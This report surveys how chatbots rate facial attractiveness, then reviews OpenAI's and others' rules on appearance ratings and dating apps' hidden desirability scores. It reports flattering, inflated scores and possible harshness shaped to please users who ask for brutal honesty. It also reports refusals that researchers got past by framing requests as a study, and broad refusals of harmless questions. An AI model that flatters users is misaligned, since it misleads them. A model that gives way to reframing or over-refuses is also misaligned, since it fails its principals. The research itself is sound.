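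Someone who asks a model only once doesn't benefit from this averaging. Based on the spread of each model's scores, chance typically moves a single score by about 0.3 points on the 7-point scale for GPT and Claude, 0.5 for Gemini and 0.7 for Grok. Single calls also rank faces less accurately. Adjusted for this lower reliability, the correlations in the table fall to about .68 for one call to GPT or Claude, .64 for Gemini and .34 for Grok. One call to GPT would therefore still predict the average ranking a little better than a typical volunteer, while one call to Grok would do much worse.

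*Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, by the psychologist Robin Kramer (2025), tested something closer to what a one-time user gets. ChatGPT and 63 people rated the same 40 White faces from 1 to 7, and ChatGPT rated them twice. *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about .52 with the average human rating. ChatGPT's two sets of ratings correlated at .64 with each other, compared with .74 for people who rated the faces twice.

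The standard correction for unreliability divides .52 by the square root of .64, which gives .65. Kramer would have found roughly this correlation by averaging many calls, so about half of the gap between his result and the .75 for GPT-5.3 could come from the number of calls. The rest may come from an older version of ChatGPT or a different set of faces.

In another experiment, Kramer showed ChatGPT 360 pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair looked more attractive, dominant or trustworthy. Its choices matched the human ratings more than 85% of the time, and almost always for attractiveness. But each pair had one face that people had rated very high and one they had rated very low. Two friends who want to know which of them is better-looking will usually be much closer in attractiveness, so the success rate for them would be lower.

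Averaging more calls makes a score more stable but not less inflated. The average of 41 Grok calls is steady but still about 2.2 points above the volunteers' average. Asking again in the same conversation would not stabilize the score in the same way, because the model's first answer becomes part of the input for the second.

### Whose scores rise the most

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Focus Group Rating of Facial Attractiveness* (Goshtasbi, Hakimi and Wong, 2024) compared scores from five face-rating websites with those from 24 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons. Both groups rated the same 40 AI-generated pictures of white women from 1 to 10, and the paper lists the results for each face. The two sets of averages correlated at .84, but the websites' scores were higher, averaging 6.9 compared with the surgeons' 5.0.

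The websites scored the faces about two points higher than the surgeons on average, but the gap was much larger for the faces that the surgeons rated lower. For the 19 faces they scored above 5, the surgeons averaged 6.6 and the websites 7.6. For the other 21, the surgeons averaged 3.5 and the websites 6.2. One woman got 2.25 from the surgeons and 5.24 from the websites.

The websites' average scores were also a poor guide to how well they matched the surgeons' ratings. AttractivenessTest had the highest correlation with the surgeons (.87) and an average score of 8.0. PrettyScale, which measures symmetry and the distances between features, averaged 8.2 but had a correlation of only .32. The study is narrow, since the faces were synthetic, young, white and female, and the judges were a small group with professional training in facial appearance. None of the five websites was a general chat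 assistant.

The chat models probably follow a similar pattern. Based on the correlations and spreads that Grandas and colleagues report, GPT would give about 3.9 to a face that the volunteers scored 2, an increase of almost two points, and about 4.9 to a face they scored 4, an increase of less than one.

The four chat models also inflated men's scores by about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than women's. The volunteers scored men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, after allowing for age and ethnicity, while the models' gap was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. PsyPost's *The gender attractiveness gap* reports that Eugen Wassiliwizky's team pooled 52 studies with data from 76 countries and found that both men and women shared the volunteers' preference for women's faces.

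The rated person's age had nearly the same effect on human and model scores. Each additional year lowered the volunteers' scores by 0.04 points. The decline was not clearly different for GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it was slightly smaller for Grok.

Relative to White faces, all four models rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points higher than the volunteers did. The volunteers rated West Asian faces 0.61 points below White ones. That gap was 0.33 to 0.41 points smaller for GPT, Claude and Grok, but Gemini's was 0.70, about the same as the volunteers'. The set had only about 13 Black and 10 West Asian faces, so different faces could easily change these results. The volunteers' own ethnicity is also unknown.

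The gap between the sexes shrank by at least two thirds, while the effect of age barely changed. A model using a narrower range for everything wouldn't explain this, because that would shrink all of these gaps together. Grandas and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have suppressed differences by sex and ethnicity, which are socially sensitive, but not by age. They call this speculative and could not test it on commercial models.

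Smaller gaps between groups bring the models closer to distributional parity but further from error parity, so they predict these volunteers' ratings less accurately for photographs of men than for photographs of women.

### Reasons and details

Chat models often explain a score by pointing to features such as balanced proportions or good skin. *Facial Analysis for Plastic Surgery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can assess such features. The researchers showed 15 AI-generated faces to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the models two questionnaires. One had 14 questions about features such as wrinkles, skin and symmetry, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of plastic surgeons. The other had 15 questions about facial proportions, and two researchers checked the models'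 answers by measuring the images.

The models got 52% to 61% of the first questionnaire right and only 32% to 39% of the second. They did well on the fullness of the cheeks (82%) and very badly on sun damage (2%). No model answered correctly for any face when asked whether it was 1.618 times as long as it was wide, the "golden ratio" of many beauty guides. Guessing would normally get some of these right, so the models probably gave the same wrong answer each time. These are old models and 15 faces is a small sample, but a model that ranks faces well can evidently still be wrong about their measurements. The reasons it gives therefore deserve more scepticism than its ranking.

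In March 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models in *Evaluation of Aesthetic Outcomes Following Botulinum Toxin Treatment*. They showed GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 photographs of 23 people before and after injections to reduce wrinkles. The models always identified the later photograph. The researchers then asked them whether the forehead, the area between the eyebrows and the area around the eyes had each improved, and repeated every test five times.

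The clinicians on the team judged that 20 of the 23 people had improved in only one area. Depending on the model, 63% to 95% of the answers counted more improved areas than the clinicians had. Grok reported an improved forehead every time. For ten of the twelve pairings of four models with three areas, always giving the most common answer would have done at least as well as the model.

This test measured changes to a face rather than its overall attractiveness, and asking about improvement may bias a model toward reporting it. The clinicians also knew which photograph was taken after treatment. Still, newer flagship models erred in the same direction as older ones did when rating attractiveness, which is a reason to doubt that newer versions have fixed the problem.

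Models can also make the same mistakes as people. Kramer tested ChatGPT for the halo effect, in which people credit attractive faces with unrelated good traits. He took pairs in which ChatGPT had already picked the more attractive face, then asked it which person looked more intelligent, more sociable and more confident. It chose the more attractive face for at least one of the three traits in 92.5% of comparisons. That is only slightly more often than chance, since three independent coin tosses would choose that face at least once 87.5% of the time. Kramer nevertheless concludes from the experiment as a whole that ChatGPT shows the effect.

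*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* covers a similar problem with judging trustworthiness and competence from faces. People make these judgements quickly and fairly consistently, but researchers widely consider them errors. Competence, unlike attractiveness, can be checked against something other than people's opinions, so a model that matches their first impressions can still be wrong about the person.

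### Why the scores are high

The most popular explanation for the inflated scores is that the models are being polite. Dolan (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* that AI "might be too polite to be an objective judge of our looks". During training, people reward the replies they prefer, so a model could learn that they prefer a 5 to a 3. Grandas and colleagues cite similar findings that models gave socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires and that one model never gave a piece of research the lowest grade. In their own test, no model gave any face a 1.

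Some evidence suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation. The face-rating websites also inflated their scores, and at least some of them weren't chat models trained to please users. According to Goshtasbi and colleagues, PrettyScale measures facial geometry and AttractivenessTest uses a network trained on 100,000 photographs that people had scored. The sites' owners may have commercial reasons to flatter visitors, or the people who scored the training photographs may have been generous.

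Models don't inflate every kind of rating. *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images* reports that ChatGPT-4 rated emotional pictures as less positive than people did. But a low rating for a picture's mood doesn't insult anyone in particular, so a model could still learn to inflate its ratings of faces to be polite.

Flattering captions could raise a model's scores even before training on human feedback, but they may have less effect on how it ranks faces. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, describes research in which neural networks developed a sense of facial beauty without being trained to. A model's ranking may therefore come largely from how it processes images, and the level of its scores largely from text, which would explain why one can be good while the other is poor.

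The training images may also affect what counts as "average". Grandas and colleagues suggest that the well-lit London photographs could look good next to the badly lit and awkwardly posed pictures on the web. That seems plausible, but the web also has many photos of celebrities and professional models, who would make ordinary volunteers look worse by comparison. So comparison with web images could either raise or lower the scores.

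None of these studies compared an open model's scores for the same faces before and after its training on human feedback. That comparison could show whether politeness or captions better explain high scores. If the scores were already high before that training, captions or other early training data would be the more likely cause, whereas a rise afterwards would make feedback more likely.

Another explanation, that models avoid the ends of the scale, can account for at most part of the inflation. Pulling scores towards the midpoint of 4 could raise the volunteers' average from 3.02 to no more than 4, but the models averaged between 4.41 and 5.21.

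A model that estimates group averages may be right to use a narrow range of scores, because those averages rarely come close to 1 or 7. The volunteers' individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.57, but much of that came from differences between the volunteers. Their absolute agreement of .27 implies that the faces' average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.8.

A model that is unsure should use an even narrower range, just as a weather forecaster with little information predicts something close to the seasonal average. With a correlation of .75, the best predictions of the volunteers' average ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. GPT's and Claude's scores also have a standard deviation of about 0.6 once chance variation between calls is removed, so their range is about right for predicting this group's opinion. Their main error is that their scores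 are centred on about 4.5 instead of 3.

Of the proposed explanations, politeness fits the chat models best, because it predicts higher scores as well as a narrower range. The models gave high scores even when rating strangers for what looked like a psychology study. But the evidence for politeness is indirect, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores would be in an ordinary chat, where the user may have said "this is me".

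### "Be brutally honest"

Many users ask models not to be polite, which is sensible, but none of these studies measured whether it works. Grandas and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so their results can't show how "be brutally honest" or "be kind" would change a score.

There is better evidence that wording affects whether a model answers at all. The system prompt in that study almost eliminated refusals. The models that Haider and colleagues tested also declined the first requests, because of the risk of identifying someone, but complied once the researchers described the task as a plastic surgery study and told them not to identify anyone.

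Besides asking for honesty, one could try to correct a model by giving it examples of what the scores mean. In the closest test, *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, GPT-4o rated 360 pictures of rocks on ten properties, and adding example images to anchor the scales made relatively little difference to its performance. The result might not hold for faces, where flattery could affect the ratings.

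Users could also easily misread a lower score given after a request for brutal honesty. They have shown that they want a harsh answer, so the model may give one just to please them. GPT's scores average about 1.4 points above the volunteers', so a drop of 2.8 points would put them about 1.4 points below. A user who expected the truth to be unpleasant might still find the lower scores more convincing.

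Researchers could test the effect of prompt wording by giving a model the same photographs under several wordings, averaging enough calls for each, and comparing the results with the same human ratings. They would need to compare rankings as well as average scores, because a prompt such as "be brutally honest" could move the model's average closer to the human one while making its ranking worse, for example by leading it to exaggerate small flaws. If the prompt lowered every score equally, the ranking would not change.

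## What do the model providers allow?

Some of the models that Grandas and colleagues tested refused to score faces until the researchers added a system prompt about psychological scales. So whether someone gets a score doesn't depend only on the provider's written rules. It also depends on the model's training, which determines how it usually responds and may make it stricter or looser than the rules intend. Other companies and individuals also add instructions when they build products on the model. If ChatGPT refuses to score someone, one of those products could still do it, even if both use the same model.

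Since 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published rules relevant to attractiveness scores. These rules don't apply to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Meta AI, whose makers write their own.

### Ungrounded inference

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the risks of the version of GPT-4 that accepts images and what OpenAI did about them. One risk is ungrounded inference, which OpenAI defines as an inference "not justified by the information the user has provided" in the image and text. The examples are the questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about people in a picture. OpenAI was concerned that answers could reinforce biases or be wrong.

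Outside experts had looked for such faults in early versions of the model. When they asked it to choose between options and explain its choice, it often produced stereotypes. When they asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight and body positivity, although the request mentioned neither.

OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse all such requests about people. It collected prompts from the experts' tests, had humans review them, and added them to the training data, paired with the reply it wanted. For a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?", the reply was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." In OpenAI's tests afterward, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences.

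OpenAI also measured the style of the refusals, counting only concise ones as correct, and that share rose from 7.5% to 50%. The 100% figure comes from requests that OpenAI had chosen as risky, so it doesn't measure how often the model refused harmless questions about people. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI calls its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

OpenAI called the blanket refusal "a conservative approach" and hoped later models might answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. It left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures, and whether blind users, who had asked for descriptions of faces, should get special consideration.

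### Is an attractiveness score ungrounded?

The card never mentions attractiveness, so applying the rule to it is an interpretation. But "who is more attractive?" differs from OpenAI's first example, "who is more dangerous?", by only one word. It also asks the model to choose between people, which is how the experts brought out stereotypes. The experts also found that when they showed the model several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favored whichever flag came first. A ranking of four friends might likewise depend on the order of their pictures.

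But an attractiveness rating is a reaction to how someone looks, so a photograph is the natural evidence for it. A photograph contains almost no evidence of whether someone is dangerous, because that depends on what they do. Models also predict people's average attractiveness rankings better than they could if pictures didn't support the inference at all.

The definition fits some answers better than others. "You are a 6", with no mention of who the raters are, is ungrounded because a selfie can't show whose ratings the score reflects. A picture does provide evidence for estimating what a named group would say. "You'd have more success in sales than your brother" is as ungrounded as guessing someone's job, even if it starts from an accurate judgement of their looks.

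A model trained on short refusals may not make these distinctions. It learns from examples, and a question about someone's looks resembles a question about their personality, so it could refuse both even if the written rule covers only one. A model can also answer questions that the rule does cover. By May 2025, ChatGPT was giving ordinary users frank opinions of their looks. We can't tell from the replies alone whether OpenAI had relaxed its approach, whether it had never intended the rule to cover attractiveness, or whether the training hadn't generalised to such requests.

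### What users and developers may not do

A system card describes one model, while OpenAI's usage policies apply to everyone who uses its services, including companies that build products on its models. The policies restrict what people do with the models, so they don't directly determine how ChatGPT replies to a question.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, prohibits "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors". The same clause appears in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). It protects the minor whose appearance is at issue, whatever the user's age. An adult who uses ChatGPT to mock a 14-year-old's photograph clearly breaks it. A product that tells a 14-year-old "you're a 4 out of 10" arguably does too, but the policy doesn't define shaming, and the developer could reply that a number isn't an insult. The clause would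 probably allow a flattering score, but a product that scores people honestly will also give some of them low scores.

For adults, the nearest equivalent is a general ban on harassment, which would apply to someone who scores a colleague's photographs to humiliate them, but not to an adult who asks about their own picture.

A broader clause prohibits the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on their behavior, personal traits or biometric data. OpenAI's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, the clause would prohibit scoring anyone's face, but it would also prohibit a football coach from asking which players are tall enough to be goalkeepers, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend.

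The wording of OpenAI's clause resembles the ban on social scoring in the European Union's AI Act. Several of the items beside it, such as inferring emotions at work and predicting crime from profiling, also resemble practices the Act bans. The Act's ban on social scoring is much narrower than OpenAI's clause. It covers only evaluations over a period of time that lead to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from, so one score for one selfie would fall outside it. OpenAI's clause doesn't contain these limits, so its effect depends on how OpenAI enforces it. It seems most likely to affect a business that scores thousands of people and keeps the results, since that looks like profiling.

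The policies also require human review when software takes high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing and education. The 2025 version mentioned only "decisions", but the 2026 version adds other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. An employer who let a model automatically reject job applicants based on their looks would break this clause. If a manager reviewed each rejection, this clause wouldn't prohibit the practice, though the clause on classification might.

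OpenAI can withdraw access to its services from people who break its policies, and they can appeal. Losing access would matter more to a company whose product depends on OpenAI's models than to a user who can switch to another chatbot.

### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI's rules for teenagers are more specific about appearance. Its Teen Safety Blueprint of November 2025, which proposes protections for the whole industry, lists "appearance ratings" among the harms to guard against. This phrase clearly covers a request to be scored out of 10, while the definition of ungrounded inference leaves that unclear.

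A month later OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), makes four commitments, including to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals. It lists body image and disordered eating among the areas in which models should take extra care, offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek trusted support offline. If a 15-year-old uploads a selfie and asks for a score, this suggests that the model should give no number, offer help with something else, such as a haircut, and perhaps mention talking to someone they trust. The announcement doesn't mention ratings, though, and "extra care" is a weaker instruction than a ban.

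In March 2026 OpenAI published policies that other developers can use to protect teenagers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects for these policies, including "Harmful body ideals and behaviors". Each policy is a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies content. According to OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a developer gives the model one policy and the content to check, such as a chatbot's draft reply. The model applies the policy's definitions and examples and returns a label. The developer's own software then acts on the label, for example by blocking the reply at once or saving it for a person to review later. Each policy also comes with test examples, so that developers who edit it can measure whether the classifications get better or worse.

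OpenAI acknowledges that this approach depends on precise definitions. The title "harmful body ideals", for example, doesn't make clear whether a friendly "7 out of 10, great smile" counts. Developers can rewrite the policy to block every appearance rating, or leave it out if they run a rating app. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't contain all of its internal rules. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families and advised on the project, said many developers otherwise start from scratch.

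### Finding the teenagers

Rules for teenagers work only if the software can identify them. People can give a false age when they sign up, so in January 2026 OpenAI said it would use a model to predict users' ages. The prediction is based on how old the account is, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, what they talk about, and the age they state. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT should apply the under-18 settings. Adults who are given these settings by mistake can remove them by verifying their age through an outside company, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

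On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and filters for teenagers' accounts. One setting reduces sensitive content, and they can't turn it off. Another feature shows a reminder before some image uploads.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Stated age is one of the inputs to the age prediction, so telling ChatGPT should have had some effect. A real 13-year-old's account might still behave differently, because testers may not reproduce the hours and habits that the prediction also relies on.

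Some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, while others failed in an area related to appearance. OpenAI had promised to add parental alerts about eating disorders, but the testers received none when they discussed disordered eating, suicidal thoughts or self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an unacceptable risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work. The institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says it controls its own results.

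Age prediction also applies only to the person using the account. An adult, or a teenager the system mistakes for an adult, can upload a picture of a 15-year-old and ask for a score. To protect the 15-year-old, the model would have to estimate age from the face, and in 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to do that. A model could estimate the age without stating it and be more cautious when the person looks young, but it would make mistakes with people near 18.

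### What applies to adults

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares how the model should treat adults and teenagers. For adults, the model should balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy, and avoid contributing to risk, harm or illegal activity. Teenagers get additional safeguards. The comparison doesn't mention attractiveness, so an adult's request for a score comes under the general rules.

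OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains how those rules rank against what people ask for. Each instruction has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, for example according to the user's age
3. Instructions from developers
4. Instructions from users
5. Guidelines, which users and developers can override just by making clear what they want

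Who can override one of OpenAI's rules depends on the level at which OpenAI sets it. Suppose OpenAI wants its models to avoid giving attractiveness scores. If it made this a system rule for teenagers, neither developers nor teenage users could override it, but if it made this a guideline for adults, a user could override it by writing "just give me a number". OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. It also gives developers broad latitude. One developer could tell the model never to comment on anyone's looks, which would override a user's request for a score, and another could tell it to start every reply with a score.

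OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis of the Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each one means. Faithfulness to intent favors answering an adult who sincerely wants a score. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with an unexplained score of 6. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, presumably including a stranger shown in the photograph. A new subsection tells models to use the conversation and other context to work out what someone intends, so a user who has spent an hour saying how much they hate their nose might get a different reply from one who is choosing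 a profile picture.

The values give a model several reasons to be careful about how it answers, but they don't settle whether it should give a score. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request for an attractiveness score is a difficult case, at least when it comes from an adult.

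Together, these rules don't clearly prohibit ChatGPT from scoring an adult's own photograph. The best argument that they do relies on reading the clause about evaluating individuals literally. Readers also can't predict ChatGPT's replies from the rules, because OpenAI stated in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully reflect them.

### LooksmaxxingGPT

ChatGPT users can make their own versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs, and offer them to others. VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You’ll Regret It* describes one called LooksmaxxingGPT, which was among the top-ranked bots in ChatGPT's "Lifestyle" category. Looksmaxxing is an online movement of mostly young men who try to maximise their looks. The bot rated people's appearance, gave them a "PSL" score, which VICE spells out as "Physical Sexual Attractiveness", and suggested improvements ranging from different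 make-up to plastic surgery. It told one user that he would never compete with "genetically superior guys" without surgery.

Business Insider, which VICE cites, reported more than 700,000 conversations with the bot. One user can start many conversations, so this figure doesn't show how many people used the bot or how many of them were teenagers.

The Model Spec helps explain how such a bot can exist on OpenAI's own platform. Someone who makes a custom GPT counts as a developer, so their instructions outrank OpenAI's guidelines. If ChatGPT's gentleness about people's looks is only a default, the maker can switch it off for everyone who uses the bot. A system rule against appearance ratings for teenagers would still apply if ChatGPT recognised the user as a teenager.

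The usage policies also apply to the bot's maker. Telling a 16-year-old that he is genetically inferior would almost certainly count as stigmatizing a minor's appearance. The same remark to a 30-year-old who chose a bot with that name and asked for its opinion doesn't clearly break any rule about appearance, although a bot that pushed vulnerable people towards surgery might break the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. OpenAI could close this gap with a rule for custom GPTs alone, without changing what ChatGPT itself tells adults.

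The bot's popularity says little about whether its scores were any good, and its harshness may have come from the maker's instructions.

### Beyond OpenAI

Microsoft took a different approach with an older technology, its Azure face-analysis service. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw features that claimed to infer people's emotions and attributes such as gender, age, hair and make-up. Attractiveness wasn't on that list. Azure offered each attribute as a separate feature, so Microsoft could remove it for every customer at once. A chat model has no separate attractiveness feature to remove. It can try to answer almost any question about a picture, so a provider that wants to prevent scores has to rely on training, filters and rules for customers, all of which can miss some requests.

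Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 prohibited the promotion of unhealthy or unattainable beauty standards and gave critiques of anyone's body shape or size as an example. The prohibition covers adults, unlike OpenAI's clause about shaming. But the example is about bodies, so a score for a face would break the policy only if it counted as promoting such a standard. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely refused in Grandas and colleagues' test, which suggests that the policy had little effect on how the model handled faces in a research setting.

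Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to comment on children's attractiveness, and Meta said it had removed the passages.

Rating apps and websites that use their own software don't have to follow any chatbot maker's policies. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes services that compare two users' scores live and declare a winner while viewers mock the loser in a chat. If a service like this used OpenAI's models, it would risk breaking OpenAI's ban on harassment, and also the clause about minors if a child took part. Neither rule would apply if the service ran its own model, trained on a public dataset such as SCUT-FBP5500.

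An iPhone app that offers such a service also needs Apple's approval. Apple's *App Store Review Guidelines* have for years excluded apps with user-generated content that people mainly use to objectify others, with "hot-or-not" voting as the example. This rule describes the original Hot or Not almost exactly. It also fits a live contest with a jeering audience fairly well, even though software produces the scores. It is a much poorer fit for an app that privately scores the user's own selfie, because nobody else votes or sees the result. A developer whose app Apple rejects can still offer the same scores on a website, which doesn't need Apple's approval.

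The table sets out OpenAI's rules by date.

| Date | Rule | Adults | Minors | Other people's faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Training of GPT-4V | Refuse ungrounded inferences about people; attractiveness not named | Same as for adults | Same refusal, whoever is pictured |
| November 2025 | Teen Safety Blueprint | Outside its scope | Names "appearance ratings" as a harm | Depends on the user's age |
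| December 2025 | Announcement of the under-18 principles | General Model Spec applies | Extra care with body image | No separate rule |
| March 2026 | Optional policies for developers | Outside their scope | Filter for "harmful body ideals" | Developer chooses what to check |
| October 2026 | Reorganised Model Spec | Five values, none specific to looks | Additional under-18 principles | Care for the people affected |
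| November 2026 | Usage policies | No harassment; broad clause on evaluating individuals; human review of high-stakes actions | Also no shaming of appearance | Same clauses protect the person pictured |

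## How have dating apps and social feeds used attractiveness scores?

OpenAI's and Apple's rules deal mostly with scores that somebody asks for or sees, but dating apps and social feeds have ranked people by desirability for years without showing them a score. A dating service can do this without software that analyzes faces, because it can calculate a rating for each person from other users' decisions to accept or reject their profile.

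### Tinder's hidden rating

Tinder shows users one profile at a time. They swipe right to like it or left to reject it, and two people who like each other can chat. In January 2016, Fast Company revealed that Tinder also gave its users an internal "Elo score", named after the system that ranks chess players. Kosoff writes in *You have a secret Tinder rating* that the company told the reporter his own score was 946, which it described as the "upper end of average". A Tinder data analyst called the system a "vast voting system". Jonathan Badeen, the head of product, compared it to a video game in which a player gains more points from opponents with high scores.

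Tinder didn't publish its formula, but the standard Elo formula shows how such a rating can work. It first predicts how likely a player with rating *A* is to beat one with rating *B*:

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))*

After the game, the first player's rating changes by *K × (S − E)*. *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K*, often 32, limits how far one game can move a rating.

Suppose an app shows Ben's profile to Ana and treats this as a game, which Ben wins if she likes him. Ben's rating is 1,000 and Ana's is 1,200, so *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If Ana likes Ben, he gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1,024. If she rejects him, he loses about 8. If Ana's rating were 800 instead, Ben would gain about 8 points from a like and lose about 24 from a rejection.

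In chess, Ana would also lose the 24 points that Ben gains. A dating service has reason to drop that rule, since it would lower people's scores whenever they liked someone. Tinder's version may have differed in other ways.

The rating influenced who saw whom. Tinder showed users people with similar scores, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Tinder scraps desirability scores*, while Whitlock, in *Tinder Changes Algorithms and Removes ‘Elo Scores’*, writes that it placed people with higher scores higher in the stack of profiles. It could have done both. If it mostly matched people with similar scores, someone with a low score would rarely have been shown to the users whose likes raised scores the most, and so would have struggled to raise their own.

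This score has a big advantage over a chatbot's as an estimate of how attractive a dating app's users find someone, because the votes come from those users. But a like can also be a response to something other than looks, such as a good joke in the profile. A single number also can only reflect shared taste. If Ana likes Ben because she has an unusual taste for men like him, the formula still counts her like as a sign that other women will want him.

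In March 2019 Tinder announced that it no longer relied on Elo. Whenever someone liked or rejected a user's profile, the new system reordered that user's potential matches within about a day. Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019) found this very similar to the old system. Other people's reactions to a user still affected whom that user saw.

Tinder now says that the most important factor in its recommendations is how actively someone uses the app. It also considers distance, interests, and how often people like or reject each profile. It recommends profiles with photographs similar to ones a user has liked, and gives pictures of festivals and beaches as examples, rather than faces. It says the algorithm doesn't track ethnicity, religion or social status, but a system that counts likes can pass on users' prejudices without recording anyone's ethnicity.

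The dating app Hinge denies having an attractiveness score. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that Hinge combines machine learning with a 62-year-old matching formula to pair people with partners they are likely to prefer, based on whom they have liked before. This method allows for more individual taste than a single rating does, but it could still favour the people most users like.

### Who gets shown

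Outsiders can't check such descriptions without a company's data. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Musa Eren Çeldir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang, 2023) uses data from a major South Korean dating platform, and Çeldir's *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023) gives a fuller account. The data cover 198,857 men and 39,939 women over 15 months. Users gave scores from 1 to 5 to the people the platform recommended, and a person's attractiveness score was the average of the scores they received.

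Every day the platform sent each user two cards, each with one person's photograph and a few basic facts. The user could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or ignore. The platform charged users to open cards and send messages, but not to accept messages.

After allowing for sex, age, region and several other characteristics, the researchers found that each extra point of attractiveness went with 64% more recommendations. The increases multiply, so the platform would recommend someone with an average score of 4 about 2.7 times as often as a similar person with an average score of 2. This doesn't prove that the platform's algorithm used the attractiveness score, because an algorithm that only predicted which cards people would pay to open could produce the same pattern.

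Women with above-average scores accepted only 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women. A man who paid to write to a popular woman therefore had a smaller chance of a conversation, which weakens the argument that favouring popular people helps users by producing more matches.

To find out whether the platform profits, the researchers trained a model to predict what each user would do with each card, then simulated 15 months of recommendations under three policies. One picked the people most likely to prompt paid actions, another picked those most likely to end in a match, and the third picked at random. These are the results for women recommended to men:

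| Policy | Popular women's share of recommendations | Messages men sent | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most revenue | 69% | 561,462 | 81,295 |
| Most matches | 52% | 453,686 | 111,845 |
| Random | 45% | 242,881 | 35,887 |

Maximising revenue produced 24% more messages than maximising matches, but 27% fewer matches. Less popular women lost the most exposure. They made up 55% of the women but got 31% of the recommendations. The two policies hardly differed in how they recommended men to women. Popular men got about two thirds of the recommendations under both, probably because they were only slightly choosier than other men.

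Çeldir concludes that some bias can raise both revenue and matches, because random recommendations did worst on both. This comparison is weak because choosing at random removes the bias towards popular people but also ignores everything the platform knows about who suits whom. The policy that produced the most matches showed popular women only slightly more often than in proportion to their numbers. A better test would keep the predictions of who suits whom and give popular and less popular people equal exposure.

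The researchers also built a mathematical model of when a platform gains from favouring popular women. In it, *q* is how much more attractive popular women are on average, on a scale where differences in personal taste run from 0 to 1. The other quantity, *α*, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much choosier their popularity makes them. A platform that maximises revenue favours popular women whenever

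*α < 2 / (2q + 1)*

If *q* is below 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the platform always favours popular women. If *q* is 0.8, the limit is 0.77. When popular women are choosier than that, so many men give up on writing to them that the platform earns more by showing other women.

A new dating platform may have less reason to favour popular people, because a high match rate brings in new users. The bias towards popular people may grow as the platform matures and focuses on revenue, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023).

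### Scoring the photograph

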